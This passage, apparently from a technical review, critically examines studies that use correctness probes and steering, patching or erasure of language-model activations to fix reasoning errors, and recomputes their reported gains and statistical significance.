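In the earlier example, the activation's first number determines the answer and its second only records errors. Suppose the incorrect state is (−3, 1) and the correct one is (3, 0). Copying the whole correct state into the incorrect run repairs the answer because it changes the first number. Copying only the second number gives (−3, 0), and the answer stays wrong.

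A gated intervention acts only when a detector predicts failure. This is sensible in practice, but it makes gains harder to interpret. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 problems, and a random disturbance gives it a 50% chance of solving each problem, regardless of its original answer. Disturbing all 100 attempts would, on average, correct 25 wrong answers and spoil 25 right ones, while disturbing only the 50 failures would correct 25 and spoil none. A fair control would therefore use the same gate with a random vector.

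In all these tests, if changing the error direction corrects $b$ wrong answers and makes $c$ correct answers wrong, accuracy over $n$ problems changes by $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$.

### A strong probe with little effect on answers

Yuan and colleagues trained a correctness probe, then tried four ways of using it to improve answers. Nine models attempted MATH-500 problems in numbered steps, and a logistic-regression probe read the last token of each trace. The table gives the probe's cross-validated AUROC on 100 problems and, where available, its AUROC on 200 new ones. The last column gives the difference in probe score between incorrect and correct traces of the same problem, in standard deviations.

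| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, cross-validated | AUROC, new problems | Difference within problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.918 | 0.724 | |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.55 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.936 | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.669 | 0.737 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.703 | 0.811 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.762 | | 0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.956 | | |
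| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.977 | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.884 | 0.852 | −0.30 |

The headline figure of 0.95 is for the 3-billion-parameter model, and the results for other models are uneven. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of intermediate size make fewer but less systematic errors, which are harder to separate. Truncation is another possible explanation. Oddly, the 72-billion-parameter model solved half as many problems as a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Traces were limited to 512 tokens, so many of the larger model's failures may be solutions that the limit cut off, which a probe on the last token could easily recognise.

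For the 3-billion-parameter model, Yuan and colleagues compared the probe with other predictors. Agreement among five sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82, and the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67. That confidence averaged 4.55 out of 5 after incorrect traces and 4.87 after correct ones. Yuan and colleagues describe the probe's first-step score (0.79, against 0.59 for text alone) as 98% of full-trace performance, but that comparison uses a full-trace score of 0.80, not 0.95. Probes trained on maths also transferred poorly to the science questions of ARC-Challenge, scoring 0.54 and 0.55.

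The control for difficulty also gives mixed results. The paper's text reports that the scores of correct and incorrect traces for the same problem differ by 0.55 to 0.83 standard deviations, but its table gives 0.13 to 0.69. If the scores are roughly normal, the table's values correspond to AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.69. For the R1 model, incorrect traces scored slightly lower than correct ones, though only 14 problems had both kinds. A probe that mostly detects hard problems is a poor guide to repairing an attempt, because moving the activations towards those typical of easy problems does not make the problem easier.

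#### Steering, selecting and retrying

For steering, Yuan and colleagues used the direction of the probe's weights, $\hat w$, and subtracted a multiple of the activation's component along it:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the component along the error direction, and $\alpha = 2$ reverses it. The tested values ranged from 0.5 to 8. In the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 2 or 3 points for most values of $\alpha$ and fell by 6 points at $\alpha = 8$. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the largest gain was 4 points, at $\alpha = 8$. If each test used the 200 evaluation problems, the 95% interval for a single accuracy would extend about 7 points either way, so the experiment supports neither a benefit nor a harm.

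The choice of direction makes the null result less informative. Steering along probe weights often works worse than steering along the difference of means, as Marks and Tegmark found for truth. Yuan and colleagues also fitted the probe to standardised activations, in which every coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, but neither their formula nor their simplified code converts the weights back to the original scale. Suppose two coordinates have standard deviations of 10 and 1, and the probe gives both a weight of 1 after standardisation. On the original scale the probe's weights are (0.1, 1), but the code would steer along (1, 1). The cosine between these two directions is only 0.77.

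Two of the four strategies do not test causality. In one, the model writes several solutions and the probe picks the one that looks least like an error. With 12 solutions per problem, the probe's choices were right 62% of the time in the smaller model and 70% in the larger, compared with 75% for a majority vote in both. About 90% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 12. This shows that the probe is bad at comparing attempts at the same problem, as one would expect if it detects difficulty.

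In the other strategy, the model reviews its solution when the probe flags it. Retrying every problem lowered accuracy by 3 points. Retrying only the answers known to be wrong raised it by just 1 point, so even a perfect detector would have helped little, because the model was poor at correcting itself when asked.

#### Patching in correct states

Yuan and colleagues regard patching as their strongest causal test. On problems with both correct and incorrect traces, they mixed activations from a correct trace into a new attempt. The published percentages match tests of 23 and 15 problems, which gives these numbers of correct answers:

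| Change to the activations | Qwen2.5-3B, out of 23 | Qwen2.5-7B, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 5 |
| Full replacement with the correct trace's state | 8 | 5 |
| 30% correct state, 70% original | 12 | 3 |
| 50% correct state, 50% original | 0 | 1 |
| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15 | 7 |
| Subtract the error direction, $\alpha = 2$ | 14 | 7 |

Their conclusion that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal" is stronger than the results support. An equal blend did far more damage than full replacement, so the harm did not grow steadily with the amount of correct state. A more likely cause is that the later layers could not use the blended states. At the same position, one trace may contain "7" and the other "plus", and the average of the two activations represents neither.

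Patching often moves activations away from their natural distribution. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), Grant, Han and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the state $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which lies outside the disc, $1.41r$ from its centre. They also found that several common interventions, including patching along a mean difference, have this effect in real models. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can activate computations that the model does not normally perform.

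A useful control would patch states from one correct trace into another correct attempt at the same problem. If accuracy also fell to zero, the damage would have nothing to do with error. Yuan and colleagues do not report this control, so the drop in accuracy they found shows only that the patch was crude. The last two rows of the table, which come closer to testing the error direction itself, show almost no effect in one model and a gain of two problems in the other.

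### Steering in ChainSearch

Nwadike and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by training their own model on ChainSearch, where every state has an exact reachability label. The model has 3 million parameters in four layers and only solves this puzzle. It first learned from about 7 million exploratory traces, then from about 800,000 solutions that include dead ends and an explicit move for backtracking. Puzzles with the same target often share a solution, so the researchers kept all puzzles with a given target in the same split. The trained model solved 71% of its test puzzles, which left many failures to study.

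Probes for the final answer performed above chance early in the trace and reached an AUROC of about 0.94 by the end. The rise was almost the same in traces with at most eight backtracks, so very long searches do not explain it. However, the outcome is easy to predict at the end of the trace, because a successful trace by then contains the target and a success marker.

Nwadike and colleagues steered with the three kinds of direction described earlier: probe weights, mean differences and vectors optimised to make correct answers more likely. They chose settings on validation puzzles and ran each test puzzle with and without steering. The main comparison of attention heads used 256 puzzles per test. At their best, the mean difference corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 right ones, and the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3. The probe direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected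 3 and spoiled 7.

By the formula above, these are changes of +0.4, +0.8 and −1.6 percentage points, and none of the 95% intervals extends above 3 points. A gain of 5 points with these settings is therefore unlikely, but a gain of 1 or 2 points would be too small for this experiment to detect.

The controls are more informative than the small net changes. Steering heads chosen for the separation between their correct and incorrect activations worked no better than steering random heads. Reversing the direction did not reliably reverse its effect, although one sign should improve accuracy more than the other if the direction controlled correctness. Steering at more points in the trace changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse. The interventions affected later computation, since they changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, but they did not consistently improve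 the reasoning.

The researchers could have missed a useful direction because they compared steering strengths on only 16 validation puzzles per setting. A 5-point improvement in accuracy is less than one extra puzzle solved out of 16, so they could easily have chosen a poor strength.

The optimised vector was also trained on a different task from the one it was tested on. During training, the text of the model's trace was fixed, and the vector was optimised only to make the correct final expression more likely. In a successful trace, that expression restates moves already made, while a failed trace may not contain the right moves at all. Neither case trains the vector to influence the search. In the test, the model wrote a new trace from the point of intervention, so the vector had to improve its choice of moves.

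### Reasoning-critical neurons

The best evidence for steering comes from *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons*, whose method, AdaRAS, changes a few neurons in the feed-forward blocks. It starts with about 15 problems per dataset and four pairs of correct and incorrect traces for each. For every neuron it averages the activation over each trace and computes a score

$$S = \bar a^{+} - \bar a^{-}$$

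where $\bar a^{+}$ and $\bar a^{-}$ are the averages for correct and incorrect traces. It keeps only neurons whose averages have opposite signs in the two groups, then selects the 50 with the largest scores in absolute value, about 0.03% of the total. A neuron that averages 0.2 in correct traces and −0.1 in incorrect ones passes the filter with a score of 0.3. One that averages 5 and 3 does not, despite the larger difference.

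At every token, AdaRAS adds $\alpha S$ to each selected neuron, with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the first neuron in the example receives an extra 0.09. Each neuron writes to the residual stream along a fixed vector, so the changes in each layer add up to one constant vector. In that sense AdaRAS also steers along fixed directions. A separate classifier predicts from the prompt whether the model will fail, and AdaRAS steers only when the classifier predicts failure. The classifier's AUROC on AIME problems was 0.83.

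The paper reports gains of more than 13 points on AIME 2024 and 2025. Converting the percentages for its main model, Qwen3-1.7B, into numbers of solved problems shows how few answers are involved:

| Benchmark | Problems | Solved without steering | Solved with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23 | 11 | 14 |
| AIME 2025 | 22 | 9 | 12 |
| AIME, extended set | 150 | 71 | 79 |
| AMC-12 (another maths contest) | 91 | 60 | 64 |
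| MATH-500 | 500 | 424 | 432 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,165 | 1,175 |
| HumanEval | 149 | 115 | 118 |
| MBPP | 378 | 260 | 273 |

Two more benchmarks, which apply stricter tests to the HumanEval and MBPP tasks, also improved. Across the eight sets in the table, steering added 52 correct answers out of 2,632, or 2 percentage points. If each set's score were equally likely to rise or fall, all eight would move in the same direction less than 1% of the time. But the paper describes a search for the best steering strength without mentioning separate data for it, and choosing the strength on the test problems would push every result upwards.

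The controls are better than in most work on steering. Steering random neurons reduced the number of solved problems to 8 on AIME 2024 and 6 on AIME 2025. Without the classifier, AdaRAS still solved 13 and 10, so the classifier explains only part of the gain. Steering neurons chosen by probe weights, with the same classifier, solved 12 and 9. The method also did not work by making the model write more. Average length in characters fell by 8% on AMC-12 and rose by 11% on HumanEval, with small changes elsewhere.

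Neurons selected on AIME worked at least as well on the other datasets, even code, as neurons selected on those datasets. This suggests a general effect on how the model generates text, which need not involve an error signal. AdaRAS also improved Qwen3-4B's scores on all ten benchmarks. With AdaRAS, Qwen3-14B solved one more problem on AIME 2025 and no additional problems on AIME 2024.

Two other results make the AIME gains look fragile. Dropping the phrase "Let's think step by step" from the prompt changed the unsteered scores from 11 to 7 on AIME 2024 and from 9 to 11 on AIME 2025, which is about as large as the effect of steering. With the shorter prompt, steering added three correct answers on AIME 2024 and none on AIME 2025.

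Steering also helped much less when the model sampled its tokens at random. The main experiments use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Under greedy decoding, steering Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a version trained to reason at length, raised the number of problems solved from 13 to 15 on AIME 2024 and from 14 to 17 on AIME 2025. The paper then repeated the test with the developer's recommended random sampling, running each set four times. Without steering, the model solved an average of 14 problems on AIME 2024 and 16.5 on AIME 2025. With steering, it gave one more correct answer across 92 attempts on AIME 2024 and one more across 88 on AIME 2025.

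Most of the advantage therefore disappeared when the unsteered model used its recommended settings. Greedy decoding can make a model repeat itself, and a small change to its activations may be enough to stop the repetition. The paper does not test this explanation, but the explanation would account for gains that transfer across subjects without assuming that the model represents error.

### Making a model show its working

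Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) obtained much larger gains in *COMPASS*. They told three models to answer maths problems directly and recorded every attention head's output at the last token of the prompt. Each head's direction was its average output on correctly answered problems minus its average on the others. During generation, they shifted the outputs of eight heads along these directions. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66.8% to 83.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 76.2% to 89.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 49.4% to 88.0% for Gemma4-12B.

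The controls are strong evidence that both the direction and the choice of heads matter. On MATH-500, steering raised the Llama model's accuracy by 4.2 points. Steering random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.3 points, and steering along random directions lowered it by 1.1 points. On GSM8K, reversing the direction reduced the same model's accuracy to 46.8%, from 65.0% without steering in that test.

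It is less clear what the direction controls. The model attempted each problem only once, so the averages contrast problems it finds easy with problems it finds hard. To choose heads, Dutta and colleagues compared the first words of correct and incorrect answers. Correct answers mostly began with "To", as in "To find the total", while incorrect ones mostly began with a dollar sign, which can open a formula. They selected the heads that pushed the model most strongly towards opening with "To".

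The steered models began to write short derivations. The average answer to a GSM8K problem grew from 93 tokens to 143 for Llama and roughly doubled in length for the other two models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning instead gave accuracies of 83.4%, 92.3% and 96.1%, so steering did about as well as the request in one model and worse in the others. The vector seems to restore the written working that the prompt had suppressed. To show that it also makes the reasoning more correct, researchers would have to steer models that already write out their working.

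The size of the intervention is another reason for caution. When comparing layers, Dutta and colleagues moved the activations of the Llama heads by about 16 standard deviations and those of the Qwen heads by about 26. Activations that far from normal might produce the right answer through a process the model never uses on its own.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, studied this risk by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could become active when an intervention pushed the later layers outside their normal range. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common measures of how far a changed activation is from normal ones did not identify which successful interventions had used a hidden pathway. The AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46, so the interventions that used one tended to be closer to normal than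 those that didn't. When Liu and Chen trained an intervention on the modified models, 81% to 100% of its successes on this task depended on the hidden pathways, except when the pathways were designed to keep every neuron within its normal range.

It is unclear how often this happens in ordinary models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one kind of trained intervention on a grammar task. Liu and Chen did not study reasoning, but their results show that a successful intervention does not necessarily reveal how the model normally solves a problem.

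### Why some interventions helped

Gating seems to limit harm more than it improves reasoning. Li and colleagues intervene only above a threshold and report small gains. Sun, Dong and colleagues also report small gains, using path-based corrections on longer problems. Fixed vectors have done worse in several tests. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), 29 settings left accuracy on medical questions practically unchanged. But COMPASS has the largest gains and no gate, and AdaRAS kept some of its advantage without its gate. Adding the gate to probe-based steering raised the AIME 2024 score by two problems and lowered the AIME 2025 score by two.

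Location does not fully explain the difference either. Nwadike and colleagues steered selected attention heads, as MAGS and COMPASS do, and gained nothing. How the heads are chosen may matter more, because a head can carry a clear signal of correctness without being a useful place to intervene. When Dutta and colleagues applied Inference-Time Intervention, which picks the heads with the most accurate probes, the Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 41% to 24%. Steering heads chosen for their effect on the first word raised accuracy.

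Many of the tests are too small to distinguish a modest benefit from none. If steering changes the outcome of 8% of problems and raises accuracy by 2 points, an experiment would need about 1,600 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Nwadike and colleagues had 16,114 test puzzles but used at most 512 for any setting, because they planned to run the full set only if the first results looked promising.

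A more basic reason to expect little from a shared error direction is that it contains no information about the particular problem. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, 52 cows each produce 5 litres of milk a day, and the model has to find the total for a week. It correctly calculates 260 litres a day, then multiplies by 30 instead of 7. The probe gives this trace an error score of 0.93, but repairing it requires the number 7, which a vector that is the same for every problem cannot supply.

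A fixed vector can change general habits, such as whether the model writes out its working, checks a result or escapes from a loop. That will help when a bad habit keeps the model from using an ability it already has, as in COMPASS. The question-specific vectors of Mehrafarin and Konstas could do more, but they are not a shared error direction.

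## Overlap between the error direction and ordinary computation

Steering along a shared error direction sometimes makes a model much worse, possibly because the model uses the same part of its activations to work out answers. The direction may also contain no information about the particular problem, which could explain why steering fails to help but not why it makes the model much worse.

### Two features on overlapping directions

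Suppose an activation contains two features: support for the right answer, $s$, along $a = (1, 0)$, and an error signal, $e$, along $b = (0.8, 0.6)$. The signal is 1 if the trace contains a mistake and 0 otherwise, so

$$h = s\,a + e\,b$$

Later layers use only the first coordinate and choose the right answer if it exceeds 0.5. A probe on the second coordinate detects every mistake, because only $e$ affects that coordinate.

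In a sound trace with $s = 1$, the activation is (1, 0) and the answer is right. Erasing the error direction $b$ changes the activation to (0.36, −0.48), and subtracting $b$ as a fixed steering vector changes it to (0.2, −0.6). Both interventions make the answer wrong. The error signal is perfectly decodable, but $a$ and $b$ have a cosine similarity of 0.8, so removing one direction damages the signal carried by the other.

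*LEACE* (2023) describes an erasure method that avoids this damage. For a yes-or-no label, its formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the group means, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. The method measures the signal along the LDA direction, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and subtracts it along $\delta$. If half the traces contain a mistake and $s$ is unrelated to $e$, this replaces $e$ with its average of 0.5 and leaves $s$ alone. The sound activation becomes (1.4, 0.3), and the answer stays right. No linear classifier can then detect the label.

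If support for the right answer is lower in traces with mistakes, LEACE also removes that part of $s$. In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) also require the erasure to preserve the covariance between the activations and a chosen task label. They prove that a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either method. A frozen language model generally makes different predictions after each, so probing with such a classifier can't show which erasure would harm the model less.

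There may also be no separate error signal. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes predicted a concept above chance even in classifiers that did not use it, whenever the concept correlated with the classifiers' main task. Likewise, a probe for error may detect only weak support for the answer.

### A direction for minus signs

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found a clear case of overlap in sign errors. They collected model solutions to determinant and integral problems, some correct and some with one wrong plus or minus sign. In five models with 14 to 72 billion parameters, they subtracted a "minus" direction from late layers at the point where the model chose the sign.

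At the highest strength, this flipped 21 of 26 wrong minus signs in Llama-3.3-70B's integrals and 35% of the wrong minus signs in its determinants. In the determinants, it also flipped 131 of 138 correct minus signs, but none of 72 correct plus signs. A random direction of equal size flipped 1 of 923 wrong minus signs across all the models. The direction therefore controls the sign in this model, whether or not the sign is correct. If a model wrote 100 minus signs and five were wrong, the intervention would, at the determinant rates, correct about two of the wrong signs and flip about 90 of the correct ones.

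A difference vector could easily include a direction that the model uses in ordinary computation. If the wrong signs in a dataset are minus more often than the correct signs are, the average difference between their activations will point partly towards minus. A probe on that direction would identify errors better than chance by detecting minus signs, not wrongness.

### Wrong answers to questions a model usually gets right

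In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Ming Liu attributes the failure of steering to this kind of overlap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each of 10,178 multiple-choice medical questions ten times. Liu labels an incorrect trace "overthinking" if it has more than 200 tokens and the model answered the question correctly in at least 60% of its attempts.

Over 99% of incorrect traces exceed 200 tokens, so the length condition excludes almost none of them. The label therefore applies to wrong answers on questions the model usually gets right, whether or not longer reasoning caused the mistake. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines harmful overthinking more narrowly, as a trace that reaches the correct answer and then changes to a wrong one.

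Another language model sorted most of the remaining incorrect traces into factual errors and broken logic. Liu then took 2,000 traces of each of the three kinds of error and 6,000 correct traces from the same questions, and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each trace.

A linear probe distinguished overthinking from the other two kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always answering "not overthinking". The paper's abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, was 62.3%. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking traces.

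This probe compares errors with other errors, so it does not show that the model can detect a mistake. All attempts at a question also share a label based on how often the model answers that question correctly, so the probe may only be recognising easy questions. Liu argues against this because a probe at the end of the prompt scored only 54.4%. However, that score is a balanced accuracy, so it should be compared with 62.3%, and a model may recognise an easy question better after working through it.

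A separate probe for distinguishing correct from overthinking traces reached 81.5% at its best layer. Liu does not give the group sizes for this test, but if it used all 6,000 correct traces, always answering "correct" would score 75%.

### What the specificity ratio measures

Liu's main evidence for overlap is the specificity ratio:

$$\text{specificity}_m = \frac{\lVert v_m - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar v}\,v_m\rVert^2}{\lVert v_m\rVert^2}$$

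Here $v_m$ is the unit vector from the average trace with error type $m$ to the average correct trace, $\bar v$ is the mean of the three $v_m$, and $\mathrm{proj}_{\bar v}\,v_m$ is the part of $v_m$ along $\bar v$. If $\bar v$ points along the first axis and $v_m = (0.94, 0.34)$, the ratio is $0.34^2 \approx 0.12$. Liu reports 0.119 for overthinking, so about 88% of that vector's squared length lies along $\bar v$.

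The formula measures how similar the three kinds of error are to one another. It does not measure any computation that produces answers, although the paper's abstract describes the result as 85–88% overlap with "task-critical computation". For three unit vectors that all have the same cosine $c$ with each other, the ratio is $2(1-c)/3$. The average cosine in the study was 0.820, which gives 0.12. We would expect a ratio near zero if all errors shifted the activations in the same direction, so the result is some evidence for a common error direction. In Qwen2.5-7B the average cosine was only 0.339, so the kinds of error were much less alike.

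Liu contrasts the ratio of 0.119 with a ratio of 0.999 for refusal, which steering can influence. The refusal direction came from harmless and harmful prompts, so it unsurprisingly has little in common with medical errors. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions would also have a high ratio, about 0.9998, but steering along it would be useless. Adding the refusal vector to the average changed the ratios to 0.851 for refusal and 0.335 for overthinking.

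The steering effect on refusal was also modest. Refusals rose from 4 to at most 9 of 50 borderline prompts, and steering the other way had no clear effect. The comparison confirms that the steering software could change the model's behaviour, but two directions are too few to establish that a direction's specificity predicts whether steering works.

Liu also looked for overlap without using correct traces. The vector from the average factual error to the average overthinking trace had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the general correctness direction. Overthinking traces therefore look more like correct ones than factual errors do. Confidence could explain this, since a model may be more confident on easy questions even when its answer is wrong.

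### The geometry of the signal

Mean differences for the three kinds of error were similar to one another, with average cosines of 0.79 to 0.86. The cosines between the corresponding probe vectors were only 0.23 to 0.54. We would expect this difference if probes give less weight to noisy directions that all three mean differences share. These cosines compare probes only with other probes, and mean differences only with other mean differences, so they don't measure the angle between a probe and a mean difference. The main text nevertheless presents them as proof that the two point in different directions.

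A small neural network did no better than a linear probe, and a classifier with a curved boundary raised the AUROC for correctness only from 0.720 to 0.734. Most of the readable signal therefore seems to be linear, though it is weak.

The evidence on dimension is mixed. When Liu fitted the three mean-difference directions on one half of the data and removed them from the other, accuracy at naming the kind of error fell by only 0.2 points, so the three directions did not contain all the information that distinguishes the errors. Removing directions fitted on the whole sample reduced accuracy from 51.4% to 25.8%, but that is below the 33.3% expected by chance, which suggests an artefact. Removing them makes the groups' averages equal over the whole sample, so a group that is slightly high in the training part must be slightly low in the test part, and the classifier learns a rule that is wrong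 for the test part.

The signal carried over to 300 science questions, where a probe trained on medical data distinguished overthinking traces from correct ones with 61.4% balanced accuracy. The error directions for medicine and science had a cosine of 0.44 in the full space, 0.87 within the three main directions of variation in the medical activations, and 0.97 within the first ten. The 0.97 is better evidence of a shared component than the 0.87, because two random directions in three dimensions have a cosine above 0.87 about 6.5% of the time.

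That component lies along the main axes of ordinary variation, where overlap with other computation is most likely. The cosine within three dimensions also fell to about 0.66 at layers 16 and 17, where most of the steering happened.

### Adding the directions

Liu tested 29 ways of adding fixed vectors to the Llama model's residual stream. The table shows the change in accuracy on 1,273 test questions (1,175 for the six general probe settings). Without steering, accuracy was about 65%.

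| Vector added | Settings | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Shared correctness direction | 1 | −12.1 |
| Mean difference for the detected kind of error | 2 | −0.2 and +0.2 |
| The same, in three or five layers | 2 | +0.2 and −1.6 |
| General or error-specific probe weights | 6 | −3.0 to −0.4 |
| Correct-versus-overthinking probe weights | 3 | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Mean differences from the end of the prompt | 4 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
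| General correctness vector, restricted to rank 1, 3 or 5 | 5 | −6.2 to −2.6 |
| Error-specific vector, restricted to rank 1 or 3 | 6 | −0.8 to +1.8 |

None of the settings significantly improved accuracy. Seven of the 29 results showed clear harm, although the abstract describes them all as approximately zero. The other 22 ranged from −2.6 to +1.8 points. With intervals of roughly 2.6 points either way, these tests could have missed a small benefit.

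At the lower strength, the vector for the detected kind of error corrected about 142 answers and spoiled about 144, a balance that a random disturbance could also produce. The shared direction did more harm, correcting about 125 and spoiling about 279. When Liu reran some of the conditions, the steered answers shifted towards one answer letter, which suggests that the vectors partly encode the choice of letter. This is plausible because Liu had read the activations after the model gave its answer.

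The rank tests do not show whether a single direction is too restrictive. Liu combined several probe and mean-difference vectors into a subspace and projected the steering vector onto its first one, three or five directions. Each projection produces one fixed vector, and the same vector is added for every question. A larger rank therefore changes the vector's direction but does not make the correction vary with the activation, which the correction in MAGS does.

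A trace's last token may also be unrepresentative of the rest. On 300 questions, Liu tested four gated versions of steering, which were applied only when a correctness probe predicted failure. The probe was trained on last tokens, and it gave over 93% of the tokens within traces a less than even chance of leading to a correct answer. Steering at every token lowered accuracy by 8 points, while the gated versions changed it by between −3.0 and +2.7 points. In a separate analysis, the probe's confidence had a correlation of −0.002 with the effect of steering on each question.

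The shared direction also reduced accuracy on the science questions, by 7 points. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, adding that model's shared direction changed accuracy by only +0.5 and +0.8 points. Liu reports the size of the push relative to the activations only for Llama (about 17%), so the push in Qwen may have been weaker. The harmful overlap may also be smaller in Qwen.

### Erasing a direction

In another test, Liu removed the overthinking direction at layer 16 with the projection

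$$P = I - \hat d\,\hat d^\top$$

where $\hat d$ is the unit vector along the difference of means. This corrected 131 answers and spoiled 177, a significant loss of 3.6 points. On about 300 questions, it cost 3.9 points, while removing each of ten random directions changed accuracy by an average of +0.3 points.

Random directions are a weak control, as they are in tests of rank. In 4,096 dimensions, each typically accounts for about 0.02% of an activation's squared length, while the overthinking direction could account for far more. Ten random directions are also a small sample. If the overthinking direction were as harmless as those ten, it would still have a 9% chance of giving the worst result.

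The projection also sets the component to zero rather than to its average. That could lower accuracy by itself if zero is far outside the component's usual range.

Liu's abstract attributes the loss to "LEACE concept erasure", but Liu says in a footnote that the full LEACE method remains untested. Liu's projection does not subtract the signal the way LEACE does. In the two-feature example, the projection spoils the right answer, which LEACE would preserve.

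Liu also tried projecting out a partly whitened direction, which lowered performance by 2.1 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. Liu suggests that whitening partly separates the error signal from the useful computation. But this direction had a cosine of 0.86 with the original one, so projecting it out leaves about half the distance between the group averages. The loss may be smaller because the erasure was less complete.

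### Entangled or necessary

Liu allows two explanations for the damage. One is entanglement, in which the error signal and the computation that produces answers use different features whose directions overlap, as in the two-feature example. The other is that correct reasoning depends on the direction. The direction might represent support for the chosen answer, which tends to be weaker in incorrect traces. The "error direction" would then track weak support rather than mistakes themselves.

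A full LEACE erasure could help distinguish the two explanations. It should remove the error signal and leave accuracy almost unchanged if the features merely overlap, but accuracy should still fall if ordinary computation depends on the quantity itself. The present results do not favour either explanation, and both may be unnecessary if the interventions reduced accuracy only by pushing activations out of their normal range.

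Liu also adapts a diagnostic from Billa's *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026). Billa applied the unembedding matrix to intermediate activations to see whether they already pointed to the right output. Across 24 concepts in five models, the results predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. For overthinking, Liu reports a score of 58.6%, compared with 81.5% for the trained probe, and concludes that the signal is not aligned with the output.

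However, the two percentages come from different tasks. The first measures how well the direction distinguishes overthinking from other errors, without using the unembedding matrix. The second is for distinguishing overthinking from correct answers. Liu also applied the matrix to the direction itself and got unrelated word fragments. This is better evidence, but *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found many directions that changed a model's behaviour even though the unembedding matrix could not decode the task from the activations.

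A learned correction gave the only significant gain. Liu trained a small neural network to move overthinking activations towards the average correct activation while changing correct activations as little as possible. The network compresses each activation to 64 numbers, so it can correct each activation differently. It fixed 140 wrong answers and made 104 correct answers wrong, a net gain of 2.8 points ($p = 0.025$).

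Liu takes this as evidence that a nonlinear method can partly avoid the overlapping computation. But the best fixed vectors gained 1.8 points, and the tests are too imprecise to distinguish that gain from 2.8. With about 30 tests, one result at this level of significance could easily occur by chance. Liu also did not compare the network with a linear correction that adapts to each activation, so any advantage could come from adapting rather than nonlinearity.

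The spread of the activations may explain why one fixed shift can do so little. Liu found that moving every overthinking trace by the difference between the group averages would bring only 58% of them closer to the correct average. If positions along that direction are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 2.5 times the gap between the averages. Many of the traces would then already be on the correct side of the midpoint between the averages, so the shift would move them too far.

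### Using the signal to abstain

A signal that cannot be used to correct answers may still be useful for deciding when a model should abstain. Liu trained a probe on layer 21 to predict whether a finished answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-out traces from the training questions and 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five simple measures, which included next-token uncertainty, reached 0.569.

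The drop from 0.716 may partly reflect a change in sampling. The training traces used a temperature of 0.8, which allows considerable randomness, and the test answers used 0.1. Correctness directions fitted at the two temperatures had a cosine of only about 0.41. Even with the temperatures matched at 0.8, steering lowered accuracy by 6.7 points in a test on 300 questions.

If the model answers only the 60% of test questions on which the probe is most confident, its accuracy rises from 66.8% to 72.3%. This filter is crude, since it withholds about 298 right answers along with 211 wrong ones, but it could be worthwhile where a wrong answer is much more harmful than no answer.

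Asking the model to state its confidence gave a slightly higher AUROC of 0.635 but lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. Agreement among ten sampled answers gave an AUROC of 0.804 but took ten times as much compute. Taking the majority answer also raised accuracy by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, without leaving any questions unanswered.

Abstention also depends on which errors the probe can detect. Subhnil and colleagues' main probe missed most of the traces that became unrecoverable partway through. If a medical probe has the same weakness, a filter based on it would miss many confident mistakes.
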